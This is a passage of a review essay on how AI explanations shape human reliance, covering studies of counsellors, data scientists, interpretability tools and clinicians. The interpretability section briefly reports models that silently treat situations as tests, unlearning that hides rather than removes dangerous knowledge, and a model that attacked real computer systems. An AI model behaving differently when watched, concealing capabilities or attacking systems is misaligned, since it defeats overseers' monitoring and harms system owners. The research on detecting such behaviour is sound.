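*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem in a European public employment service. Counsellors estimated each newly unemployed person's risk of staying out of work for a year or more, and could keep or change an algorithm's assessment. At three job centres, 79 counsellors also saw the six features that SHAP ranked highest, while 77 counsellors at three other centres saw none. The algorithm associated a college education with higher risk, but the counsellors' changes implied that they associated it with lower risk.

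When the algorithm rated someone as high risk, explanations lowered the accuracy of the counsellors' final assessments by about 14 percentage points if they listed education as a feature, and by about 3.5 points if they didn't. Most of the extra loss came from cases where counsellors changed the algorithm's assessment. This fits the idea that people dismiss a system whose reasons contradict their own, but with only six centres, local differences could explain part of the result.

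The counsellors' confidence is harder to explain. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) proposed that counsellors would be more confident when an explanation overlapped with their own reasons. But in Wan and colleagues' data, seeing the contradictory feature made counsellors more confident when they kept the algorithm's assessment and less confident when they changed it. The explanation may have persuaded those who kept it.

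### Predicting what a model will answer

Users also have beliefs about how an AI will behave, and often assume it will answer as they would. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, tested whether explanations correct this assumption. Belief bias is the tendency to judge a statement by whether it is believable instead of by its logic. In their first experiment, 123 people read short passages with questions, predicted which words a language model would pick as its answer, and saw the model's real answer after each prediction.

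In one study, explanations helped people abandon a mistaken belief about an AI model. The model had learned to answer a question by finding the question's last word in the passage and choosing its first occurrence. Without explanations, people predicted the model's answer only 16 percent of the time, and chose the correct answer to the question 48 percent of the time, as if the model were competent. When the researchers highlighted the ten words that had most influenced the model's answer, people predicted that answer 58 or 69 percent of the time, depending on how the researchers calculated the highlights.

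People may not have learned much about the model in general, because they could see the highlights while making their predictions, and the highlights could have revealed the answer. Highlights also raised the share of correct predictions about a good model from 45 percent to about 80 percent, even though people's own beliefs should have been a decent guide to what that model would do.

The second experiment comes closer to an estimate of capability. Forty-eight people compared explanations from two models and chose the one they thought would perform better. They told the good model from the silly one 89 or 95 percent of the time. When the alternative was a mediocre model, they chose correctly 85 percent of the time with one method of highlighting and 52 percent with the other, which is close to chance. With the second method, about half of their comments were complaints that the highlighted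 words were irrelevant. The result shows that people struggle when neither model's reasons look clearly wrong. It does not show that they favoured reasons they already held, because González and colleagues did not measure what each person believed beforehand.

### Recent tests with mixed results

*Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) tested for confirmation bias directly and did not find strong evidence of it. Some participants saw mixed explanations, in which information about a claim's content pointed one way and information about its social context pointed the other. They rated these explanations as useful even though the explanations did not help them detect misinformation. The researchers suspected that participants were picking out the half they agreed with. If so, these participants should have revised their answers less, and become more confident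 in them, than participants who saw other kinds of explanations. But participants in every group mostly kept their first answers.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports a similar null result. Each extra point of initial confidence lowered the odds that people would adopt a conflicting AI answer by about 42 percent, and this effect did not differ detectably between two kinds of explanation. The comparison did not include a group without explanations, and confident people may have had good reason to keep their original answers.

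Studies of AI advice without explanations disagree, partly because they measure different things. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of self-diagnosis, cites earlier work in which advice that agreed with people's first judgement raised their certainty more. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which analyses 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after AI advice, found the largest changes when the AI contradicted people, and almost none when it agreed with a firmly held belief. That does not rule out confirmation bias, because someone who is already 95 percent sure has little room to become surer. The size of a change has to be compared with the change the evidence justified.

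A similar bias could arise before users weigh any information, when they choose what to look at. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI made more use of its explanations, while those who reported relying on it less made more use of the underlying evidence. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The correlations were small, but they suggest that sceptics and believers may be looking at different information.

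*When more precision is worse* (2026) asked people to rate an AI's performance after seeing its explanations, which is closer to estimating its capability. Ratings were higher when features such as direction and distance stayed the same across explanations than when they varied, and the gap was larger when people agreed with the AI. People's ratings therefore depended more on the explanations when they agreed. If they had simply credited the AI for agreeing with them, they would have paid less attention to the explanations. The researchers could not assign people to agree or disagree, so the cases that people agreed with may also have differed in other ways.

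## Data scientists and researchers using interpretability tools

People who build and study AI models help decide whether a model is ready for use, so when they misread an explanation, the mistake can affect everyone who later relies on the model. They might seem less likely than ordinary users to make this mistake, because they can inspect the data and compare thousands of predictions. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied whether data scientists could spot a faulty model using two popular tools. They interviewed six data scientists about problems they had faced at work, built those problems into a task, and watched eleven participants attempt it. They then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience.

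### Two ways to break down a prediction

The data came from the 1994 US census, and the models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. One tool fits a generalised additive model (GAM), which scores each characteristic separately and adds up the scores. Suppose a model starts from −1.2 and adds 0.6 for being 45, 0.9 for a college degree and 0.3 for working 50 hours a week. The total is 0.6 in log-odds, or a 65 percent chance of a high income. The tool draws a curve for each characteristic with the score at every value, so the curves together show the whole model.

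The other tool was SHAP, which also produced the feature scores in the used-car and apartment experiments. It works on models that are too complicated to draw as separate curves, and it divides the credit for a single prediction among the characteristics. Suppose the average prediction is a 20 percent chance of a high income, and the prediction is 30 percent for someone with a degree, 40 percent for someone who is married, and 70 percent for someone who is both. The degree adds 10 points if SHAP counts it first and 30 if it counts marriage first, so the degree gets the average, 20. Marriage adds 20 points if counted first and 40 if counted second, so it gets 30.

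The two scores add up to the 50-point difference from the average prediction, as they should. But they don't show that a degree adds three times as many points for a married person as for an unmarried one. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because a complete and perfectly faithful explanation of a model would be the model itself.

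### Faults that the plots displayed

Each of the eleven participants received a trained model, the data, a printed tutorial and one of the tools. Six used the GAM and five used SHAP. They answered questions, such as how age and income were related, that pointed towards each problem. Kaur and colleagues counted a problem as found if a participant expressed any confusion or suspicion about it, or wanted more tests.

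| Problem | What there was to notice | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 10% of high earners had the average age, 38, in place of their own | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal employees appeared under three different names | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education appeared twice, which split its importance | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Working hours came in four arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
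| Old data | A model of 1994 incomes might not work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | 20 misclassified people are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

Participants did best on the last two problems, which required general knowledge more than a tool. They succeeded in 11 of 44 chances (25 percent) on the four faults planted in the data. Yet on a seven-point scale, their average confidence was 5.6 that they understood the plots and 5.0 that the explanations were reasonable.

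The error came from the missing ages. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 people, including 250 high earners. Twenty-four of the 1,000 are 38 years old, and 8 of those 24 are high earners. If another 25 high earners have missing ages that are filled in as 38, the share of high earners at that age rises from 33 percent (8 of 24) to 67 percent (33 of 49). A model trained on these data will rate 38-year-olds as likely high earners, and someone who accepts the pattern will overestimate how well the model predicts the earnings of people who are really 38.

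The plots showed this fault faithfully. The GAM curve had a spike at 38 because the model did give that age a high score. One participant saw the spike and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another, who used SHAP, checked the raw data, found the same pattern and gave the highest possible confidence ratings. But the raw data contained the same fault, so finding the pattern there did not confirm that the model was right.

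Some participants trusted the tools because other people used them. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". This fits the suggestion in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* that believing a source is authoritative can make people mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. Two participants instead made little use of their tool because its plots did not explain enough.

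Every participant had a tool, so the sessions can't show whether the plots made people worse at finding faults. Participants might have found even fewer without them. The sessions are good evidence, though, that experienced people can look at a faithful plot of a faulty model and explain the fault away.

### Plots with the wrong labels

In the survey, Kaur and colleagues also tested the effect of false explanations. About half of the respondents saw the real plots. The others saw plots of overall importance and of individual predictions with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important.

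People who saw the false plots were less confident that the model was reasonable, and the GAM users among them were more sceptical than the SHAP users. But people who saw the false plots were not detectably more likely to mention any suspicion, and they did not rate the model as less ready for deployment. Across all groups, about two thirds of respondents rated the model's readiness above the midpoint of the scale.

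Many respondents seem to have based their deployment ratings on the performance figures. Both models were right on about 90 percent of test cases, and one respondent wrote that the numbers seemed good and that, in their experience, such numbers favoured deployment. If the test cases also contained the planted faults, that figure would not have exposed them. Other respondents invented reasons to fit the plots. One who saw real plots wrote that widowed people earn more because they are likely to inherit assets, and one who saw false plots wrote that the listed features made "actual sense". Without a group that saw only the performance figures, the study cannot show whether plots of either kind made people more willing to deploy the model.

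Few respondents understood the plots. Only 5.6 percent could accurately describe the score axis on the plots of individual predictions, and 1.9 percent could do so for each of the other two types of plot. Respondents who felt they understood the plots did read them more accurately (r = 0.49), and GAM users read their plots more accurately than SHAP users did. In an exploratory analysis, respondents with more machine-learning experience had less confidence in the models (r = −0.27) and gave lower deployment ratings, so experience seems to have offered a little protection against overtrusting the models.

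### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also overrate their understanding of much simpler machines. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step accounts of how four of them worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the items. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, stories or procedures such as cooking pasta.

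Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, summarise four suggested causes. People overestimate how much they will remember of something they have seen. They think they know how the parts of a system work together because they can name the parts. They have no clear idea of what a complete explanation would include, and they rarely have to give one. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people may also confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how it works. A data scientist who can produce a SHAP plot with one line of code could easily make that mistake.

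Chromik and colleagues tested whether feature scores create the same illusion in people without technical training. Participants acted as private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests with an AI's prediction of each one's default risk. Red shading marked details that raised the predicted risk and blue marked details that lowered it, using amounts calculated with SHAP. Forty people took part in moderated video calls, and 107 did so online without a moderator. They rated their understanding of the AI from 1 to 7 at each stage.

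| Stage | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After studying predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the AI works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting its output for new requests | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how well they had predicted | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Guessing on the eight-question test would give about 1.9 right answers. The moderated group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66, so both had learned a little. Participants' ratings of their own understanding hardly changed while they were making predictions, but fell when they saw their results. Writing an explanation lowered ratings significantly in the moderated group, whose members spent about 11 minutes on it, but not in the online group, whose members spent about 7.

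The explanations were responsible for only part of the overconfidence. Online participants already rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any explanations. The rating rose by 0.42 points after they saw them, though some of that increase may have come from the extra time with the table. After seeing their results, participants rated their understanding lower than they had at the start. Nobody took the test without explanations, so the study can't be used to tell whether explanations widened the gap between felt and actual understanding. The video-search experiment did include a group without explanations, and it found that explanations raised participants' confidence in their predictions without improving the predictions.

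Feature scores may encourage this illusion because they don't show how features combine. Some participants formed rules from a few cases, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, and missed that another feature, such as gender, also affected those predictions. Someone who believed this rule would expect the AI to treat all rural, self-employed applicants the same way. SHAP had reported how much each feature contributed to individual predictions, and participants mistakenly turned those contributions into a general rule.

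### A neuron that seemed to recognise song titles

Some tools that researchers use to look inside language models can produce a convincing pattern that doesn't hold. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a clear example in BERT, a 2018 language model. BERT turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. The researchers treated each position in the list as a neuron and tried to work out its meaning by reading the sentences that produced the highest values there.

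The Quora questions that scored highest for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs, including one by Eric Clapton and one by Johnny Cash. Anyone who looked only at these questions would have concluded that the model had a neuron for detecting song titles. But the top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described events such as the Battle of Britain. In the top sentences from a collection of novels, characters took things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Someone who believed the first interpretation would also have wrongly denied that the neuron had anything to do with dates.

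To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in groups of ten sentences, without knowing whether a group contained top-scoring sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern for 80 percent of the 25 neurons they examined and for 82 percent of 33 random directions, each a random weighted mix of all 768 numbers. Both found one in only 14 percent of the 29 groups of random sentences. Comparing the neurons only with random sentences would have made them seem to have real meanings, but patterns were about as common for random directions, so they were no evidence that individual neurons had special roles.

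Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists of numbers, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction resemble one another. Each collection of text also occupies its own region, so the sentences at the far end change when the researcher switches from Quora to Wikipedia. BERT had a real ability to group similar sentences, but a researcher who looked at only one collection would have mistaken this ability for a specialised detector.

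Some meanings did carry over from one collection to another. The researchers checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's value rose. Within any one collection, about a quarter of word-neuron pairs showed such a trend. For 5.9 percent of pairs, the trend ran in the same direction in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages, about twice the 3 percent expected if the trends were unrelated. Testing an interpretation on several collections can therefore help confirm it, not only show that it is false.

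The experiment shows how a method can mislead, but not how many researchers it has misled. The team's own pilot work on a single collection had, however, suggested clear meanings for many neurons.

### Controls for hidden features

Many researchers now look for concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. If they label a feature by reading the text that activates it most, they can make the same mistake as with neuron 221. A feature that responds to contracts in a collection of legal documents might respond to any formal writing elsewhere, so it again helps to test the label on other kinds of text.

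Another useful control is an untrained network with random weights. If an autoencoder finds a feature for the days of the week in both a trained model and an untrained copy, the feature is not evidence that the trained model learned about weekdays, though it may well have. The untrained copy has learned nothing, so the pattern could come from the words themselves. This control is stricter than Bolukbasi's random directions, which still used a trained model.

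An autoencoder may also fail to separate out a concept that the model uses, and a researcher who finds no feature for it might wrongly conclude that the model lacks it. To check, the researcher can train a simple classifier on labelled examples to detect the concept in the model's internal activity, then test it on new examples. If the classifier succeeds, the activity contains information about the concept, though the model may not use it.

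Researchers can test whether a model uses some piece of information by copying part of its internal activity from one input to another and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that this test can create an illusion, because the copied activity may affect the output by a route the model doesn't normally use. A researcher would then conclude that the model has a mechanism it doesn't have. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov's definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov's team trained and evaluated its methods. If they are right, a researcher who applied the definition strictly could reject a correct explanation.

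Recent work on single neurons is more encouraging than the BERT study. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons in newer models by what they add to the model's output as well as by what activates them. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. The two studies don't directly conflict, because Bolukbasi and colleagues used "neuron" to mean a position in BERT's final summary of a sentence, while Shone and Dunlap used it to mean a unit inside the model that adds a fixed pattern to the model's activity.

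Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to correct an estimate that was probably too low. Some developers try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and treat a lower test score as success. Someone who saw only the score would conclude that the knowledge was gone. With the help of the neurons, Shone and Dunlap showed that most of the methods tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

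### Putting internal activity into words

Someone still has to interpret a list of features, but newer tools skip that step by describing a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) presents a method that uses two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn a list of internal numbers into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals.

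This training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. The researchers still found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and that they included details such as a user's occupation when the conversation implied it. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, descriptions indicated that the model had treated some situations as tests without saying so in its output.

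A fluent description of a model could easily mislead a reader. Suppose it says that the model suspects a test and is answering carefully for that reason. The network that wrote the description is also a language model, and it might have added the motive because it sounded plausible. The reader would then credit the model with strategic thinking because of one invented clause. A description may also omit a suspicion that the model does have, which could lead the reader to make the opposite error.

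As a control, a researcher could remove from the prompt any cues that suggest a test and see whether both the description and the model's behaviour change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran similar checks on their audit findings by varying prompts and using other interpretability techniques. A researcher could also delete the doubtful clause from the description and rebuild the numbers from what remains. If the result is just as close to the original, the clause probably carried no information.

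A benchmark also tested the method on a more practical task, investigating a deliberately misaligned model. AI agents that could use the method's descriptions did better than agents with other tools, which is evidence that the descriptions contain useful information. But the investigators were AI agents, so the result doesn't show whether human researchers would believe too many of the descriptions.

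Tools that return single words have similar problems. The Jacobian lens, another technique from Anthropic, lists words for the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. A model asked for the capital of the country where the Brandenburg Gate stands might represent "Germany" before it answers "Berlin". If noise kept "Germany" off the list, a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model had skipped that step. A stray word could also lead the researcher to infer a concept the model never represented.

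Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that mostly discards the sources of poor results and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original did, though they present the work as preliminary. But the filter may make a list look more trustworthy than it is, because readers no longer see the odd words that would have been a warning.

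Two of the main research groups have scaled back their goal of explaining models completely. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and Smith) reported that Google DeepMind's team had moved from reverse-engineering models to solving practical safety problems. In 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey) announced a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which increases the need for tools that look inside them.

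According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey says the concern that such models are harder to monitor makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect internal activity directly. Researchers also use interpretability to investigate why a model misbehaved, including in recent cases where Claude attacked real computer systems. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, so a false motive in a tool's description could lead researchers to the wrong cause.

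## Clinicians shown heatmaps with a diagnosis

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers of medical AI to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. The hope is that a doctor who knows what a disease looks like will notice when a model's reasons make no medical sense. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in a randomised experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

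### A pneumonia model that looked at bones

Each clinician read descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For every patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. According to The Hospitalist, they saw two patients without AI, then six with a model's predictions, then one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see the predictions with heatmaps (226) or without them (231).

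One biased model, which researchers had trained to predict age but presented as a pneumonia model, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reproduces one of its heatmaps, which highlights the collarbones, chest bones and spine, where low bone density is a sign of age. Pneumonia is a lung infection, and for a patient who had it, the standard model's heatmap highlighted part of a lung. Clinicians should therefore have recognized from the highlighted bones that the biased model's prediction depended on something other than the disease. The patient with the highlighted bones did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway.

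| Condition | Change from baseline, in points (95% interval) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (baseline) | – | 73.0% (68.3 to 77.8) |
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | 75.9% |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) | 77.4% |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) | 63.9% |

When shown biased predictions, clinicians who also saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The biased predictions had lowered accuracy by about 11 points, so heatmaps clearly did not undo the whole loss. But the study's conclusion that they "did not mitigate" it is stronger than the data allow, because heatmaps could have recovered more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse.

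Clinicians' accuracy was 14.2 points lower with the biased models than with the standard one when they saw no heatmaps, and 13.5 points lower when they did. The gap should have grown if heatmaps had made all advice more persuasive, and shrunk if they had helped clinicians spot the bad advice. It barely changed, although the estimate is uncertain by several points.

Clinicians may have missed the warning because they were not looking for one. Nearly 67 percent did not know that a model could be systematically biased, Healthcare Dive reports. A heatmap also shows which part of an image influenced the model, but not what about that part mattered. To infer from a highlighted collarbone that the model is estimating the patient's age, a clinician has to know that such shortcuts exist and that bones reveal age. The researchers suggest that a description in words might work better.

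Some clinicians may have found the heatmaps strange, thought less of the model, and still let its prediction influence them. The main outcome, diagnostic accuracy, cannot show whether this happened. In the cat-and-dog experiment, boxes over trees did lower people's estimates of the system.

### Boxes and example images

Explanations for medical images come in two common forms. A local explanation marks the part of this patient's image that led to the answer. A global explanation describes how the system works in general, such as by showing the typical example of a disease that it compares images with. Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) compared the two in an experiment with 220 US physicians, 132 radiologists and 88 who worked in internal or emergency medicine. Most of the 220 were still in training.

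Each physician examined eight chest X-rays with advice from a fictitious AI, which was wrong on two of them. Some physicians saw the advice explained with boxes drawn on the X-ray, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis beside the patient's. Three expert radiologists made both kinds of explanation. The researchers chose the AI's stated confidence at random, between 65 and 94 percent.

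| Advice | Explanation | Correct diagnoses | Average time on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Boxes | 92.8% | 19.0 seconds |
| Right | Example image | 85.3% | 22.7 seconds |
| Wrong | Boxes | 23.6% | 19.6 seconds |
| Wrong | Example image | 26.1% | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes helped when the advice was right. On an X-ray of a rib fracture, 64 percent of physicians with a box reached the right diagnosis, compared with 46 percent of those with an example image. A box shows the physician where to look for a thin line that is easy to miss, while an image of another patient's fracture does not. This suggests that the box worked partly as extra advice about location, and not only as a reason for the answer.

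When the advice was wrong, the small difference between the two forms could easily be chance. A simple calculation that treats every diagnosis as independent gives a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Physicians did badly with both forms, but they never read the same X-rays without AI, so the experiment cannot show how many of their errors the advice caused.

Prinster and colleagues also measured simple trust, or "reliance without verification". They divided how closely a physician's diagnosis agreed with the AI's advice by the seconds the physician spent considering it. Quick agreement gives a large positive score, quick rejection gives a large negative score, and slow decisions give scores near zero. Boxes produced higher scores than example images, whether the AI was right or wrong. The researchers warn that boxes may encourage physicians to accept wrong advice too readily.

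However, the score combines two things that can vary separately. Reading a box on an X-ray takes less time than comparing two X-rays, so a physician could reach the same decision sooner without trusting the AI more. The accuracy figures for wrong advice do not show a clear increase in overreliance. The form of explanation also did not detectably change how useful physicians found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses.

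### Evidence that heatmaps can help

The most favourable recent result comes from mammography. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which Pesapane's team in Milan asked six breast radiologists to read 200 mammograms alone, then with an AI's assessment, and then with the assessment and a heatmap. The sessions were at least a month apart. On 30 percent of the mammograms, the researchers secretly moved the AI's assessment by one category on a scale of suspicion.

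Half of the altered assessments appeared before the radiologist had decided. Radiologists followed 36.1 percent of these without heatmaps and 17.8 percent with them. The other half appeared after a first reading, and radiologists then wrongly changed a correct assessment in 33.9 percent of cases without heatmaps and 17.2 percent with them. The researchers call this second error anchoring, but overreliance describes it better because the radiologists abandoned their own first judgement.

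The heatmaps may not be the only reason these errors halved. If the heatmap session came last for everyone, the radiologists had already read the same mammograms twice and had more practice with the AI. The altered assessments were also unusual mistakes because the model had not made them, so a heatmap from the original model could have highlighted evidence for the original category and against the false one. When a model makes its own mistake, its heatmap comes from the same faulty computation, as it did with the highlighted bones.

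*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent alone, 87.7 percent with an AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and a heatmap. The additional gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant. A wider review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, includes 13 studies of how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found harm. This count gives small and large studies equal weight and combines explanations of right advice with explanations of wrong advice.

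Explanations can also reduce the opposite error, rejecting good advice. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, 125 people looked for bleeding in brain scans with help from an AI, and they were less likely to reject its correct predictions when those predictions were annotated. Rejecting correct advice hurt their performance more than accepting wrong advice, so an explanation that makes people more willing to agree could raise average accuracy even if it never helped them spot the AI's mistakes.

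### Written reasons and cited sources

Language models can give their reasons in words, which should avoid the ambiguity of a bright patch on a heatmap. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists, 20 of whom specialized in neuroradiology, to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. One group saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Another saw five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification, and a third saw step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. All the radiologists diagnosed the same 20 cases.

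| Output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone, in points (95% interval) | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did best, scoring 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis (interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues argue that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's errors. The last column supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five, because they followed about as many wrong diagnoses with the reasoning as with almost no explanation.

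Part of the advantage came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason in steps made it right on one more case in 20. Step-by-step reasoning still did better after a statistical adjustment for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, but it had no significant effect among cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong. Radiologists also agreed with correct diagnoses about as often when the reasoning contained errors (94.0 percent) as when it did not (90.8 percent), which suggests that many were not checking the steps closely.

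In a study by Song's team in Seoul, reported in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, ten readers assessed 100 chest cases with suggestions from language models. When the rationale was of higher quality, readers rejected fewer correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) but accepted more incorrect ones (odds ratio 1.71). In one case, the model mistook a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura for a synovial sarcoma. It described the scan persuasively, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. However, the researchers did not randomise rationale quality, and a hard case might produce both a plausible rationale and an uncertain reader.

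Cited sources have a similar effect. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone, then showed them answers from a system called CORA with the documents it cited. Physicians rated whether each source supported the answer and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, as they corrected 110 wrong answers but gave up 23 right ones.

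When CORA was right and the physician was wrong, physicians switched answers in 76.9 percent of cases if they thought a source supported CORA, and in 34.0 percent if they did not. When CORA was wrong and the physician was right, physicians kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported CORA, compared with 23 of 25 if they did not. Chanda and colleagues call this a key safety risk.

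By the same counts, physicians' reliance on supported answers was sensible on average, even though it failed badly in particular cases. Among cases with apparent support where only one of the two was right, CORA was right 121 times and the physician 23 times, so physicians would have done better to switch to CORA's answer every time. Without apparent support, CORA was still right 50 times and the physician 25, so switching more often would have helped there too. The experiment had no group that saw CORA's answers without sources, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably.

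### Opinions of the system

Most of these experiments measured diagnoses, and some added ratings of trust, confidence or usefulness. Few had clinicians estimate what share of cases the system would get right, so the results are better evidence of reliance than of perceived accuracy. Reliance can change without a matching change in perceived accuracy. The radiologists in Spitzer's study rated the three kinds of output as about equally helpful, although they followed wrong diagnoses far more often with one of them.

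Clinicians do sometimes rate an AI lower when its advice is wrong. In Prinster's experiment, radiologists rated correct advice about 1.2 points more useful than wrong advice on a scale from −4 to 4, but the difference was only 0.4 points among the other physicians. The review of AI-assisted decisions included ten studies of attitudes. Four found that explanations could raise trust or similar attitudes, three found that explanations lowered such attitudes, and three found no effect. Some of these declines occurred when the AI was explaining wrong advice, so lower trust was appropriate.

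### What specialists can check

Experience protects clinicians to some extent. The clearest figures come from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. The experiment tested AI advice but did not compare explanations. Twenty-seven radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, which established the AI's credibility, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong.

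| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well with good advice, so experience made a visible difference only when the AI was wrong. In those cases, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. In Song's study, greater expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion. When shown heatmaps, the two most experienced radiologists in Pesapane's study still made biased decisions on about one in six altered cases, though two people are too few to represent experienced radiologists.

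A specialist can check whether a marked fracture exists, whether a nodule has the described shape, and whether a highlighted region is relevant to the disease, but she cannot see how faithfully the explanation reflects what the model used to reach its diagnosis. Even if a heatmap covers the right part of a lung, the model could be responding to a blur or a piece of equipment there. She also cannot infer from one sensible explanation how well the model will perform on other kinds of patients.

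Specialists also learn less from explanations. Morton, in *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, reports that in an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, annotated advice significantly improved the accuracy of internal and emergency physicians. Radiologists' accuracy rose slightly but not significantly, though they became more confident. By contrast, specialists in Spitzer's study gained 13 points from step-by-step reasoning on cases in their own field, about as much as the whole sample.

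An AI can change where a radiologist spends time looking. In a 2026 experiment described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI had missed the cancer. They also looked at those cancers less often and for less time. A heatmap does little to prevent this kind of mistake, because it draws attention to what the model found and away from what it overlooked. A specialist has to search the rest of the image as if the AI had not read it.

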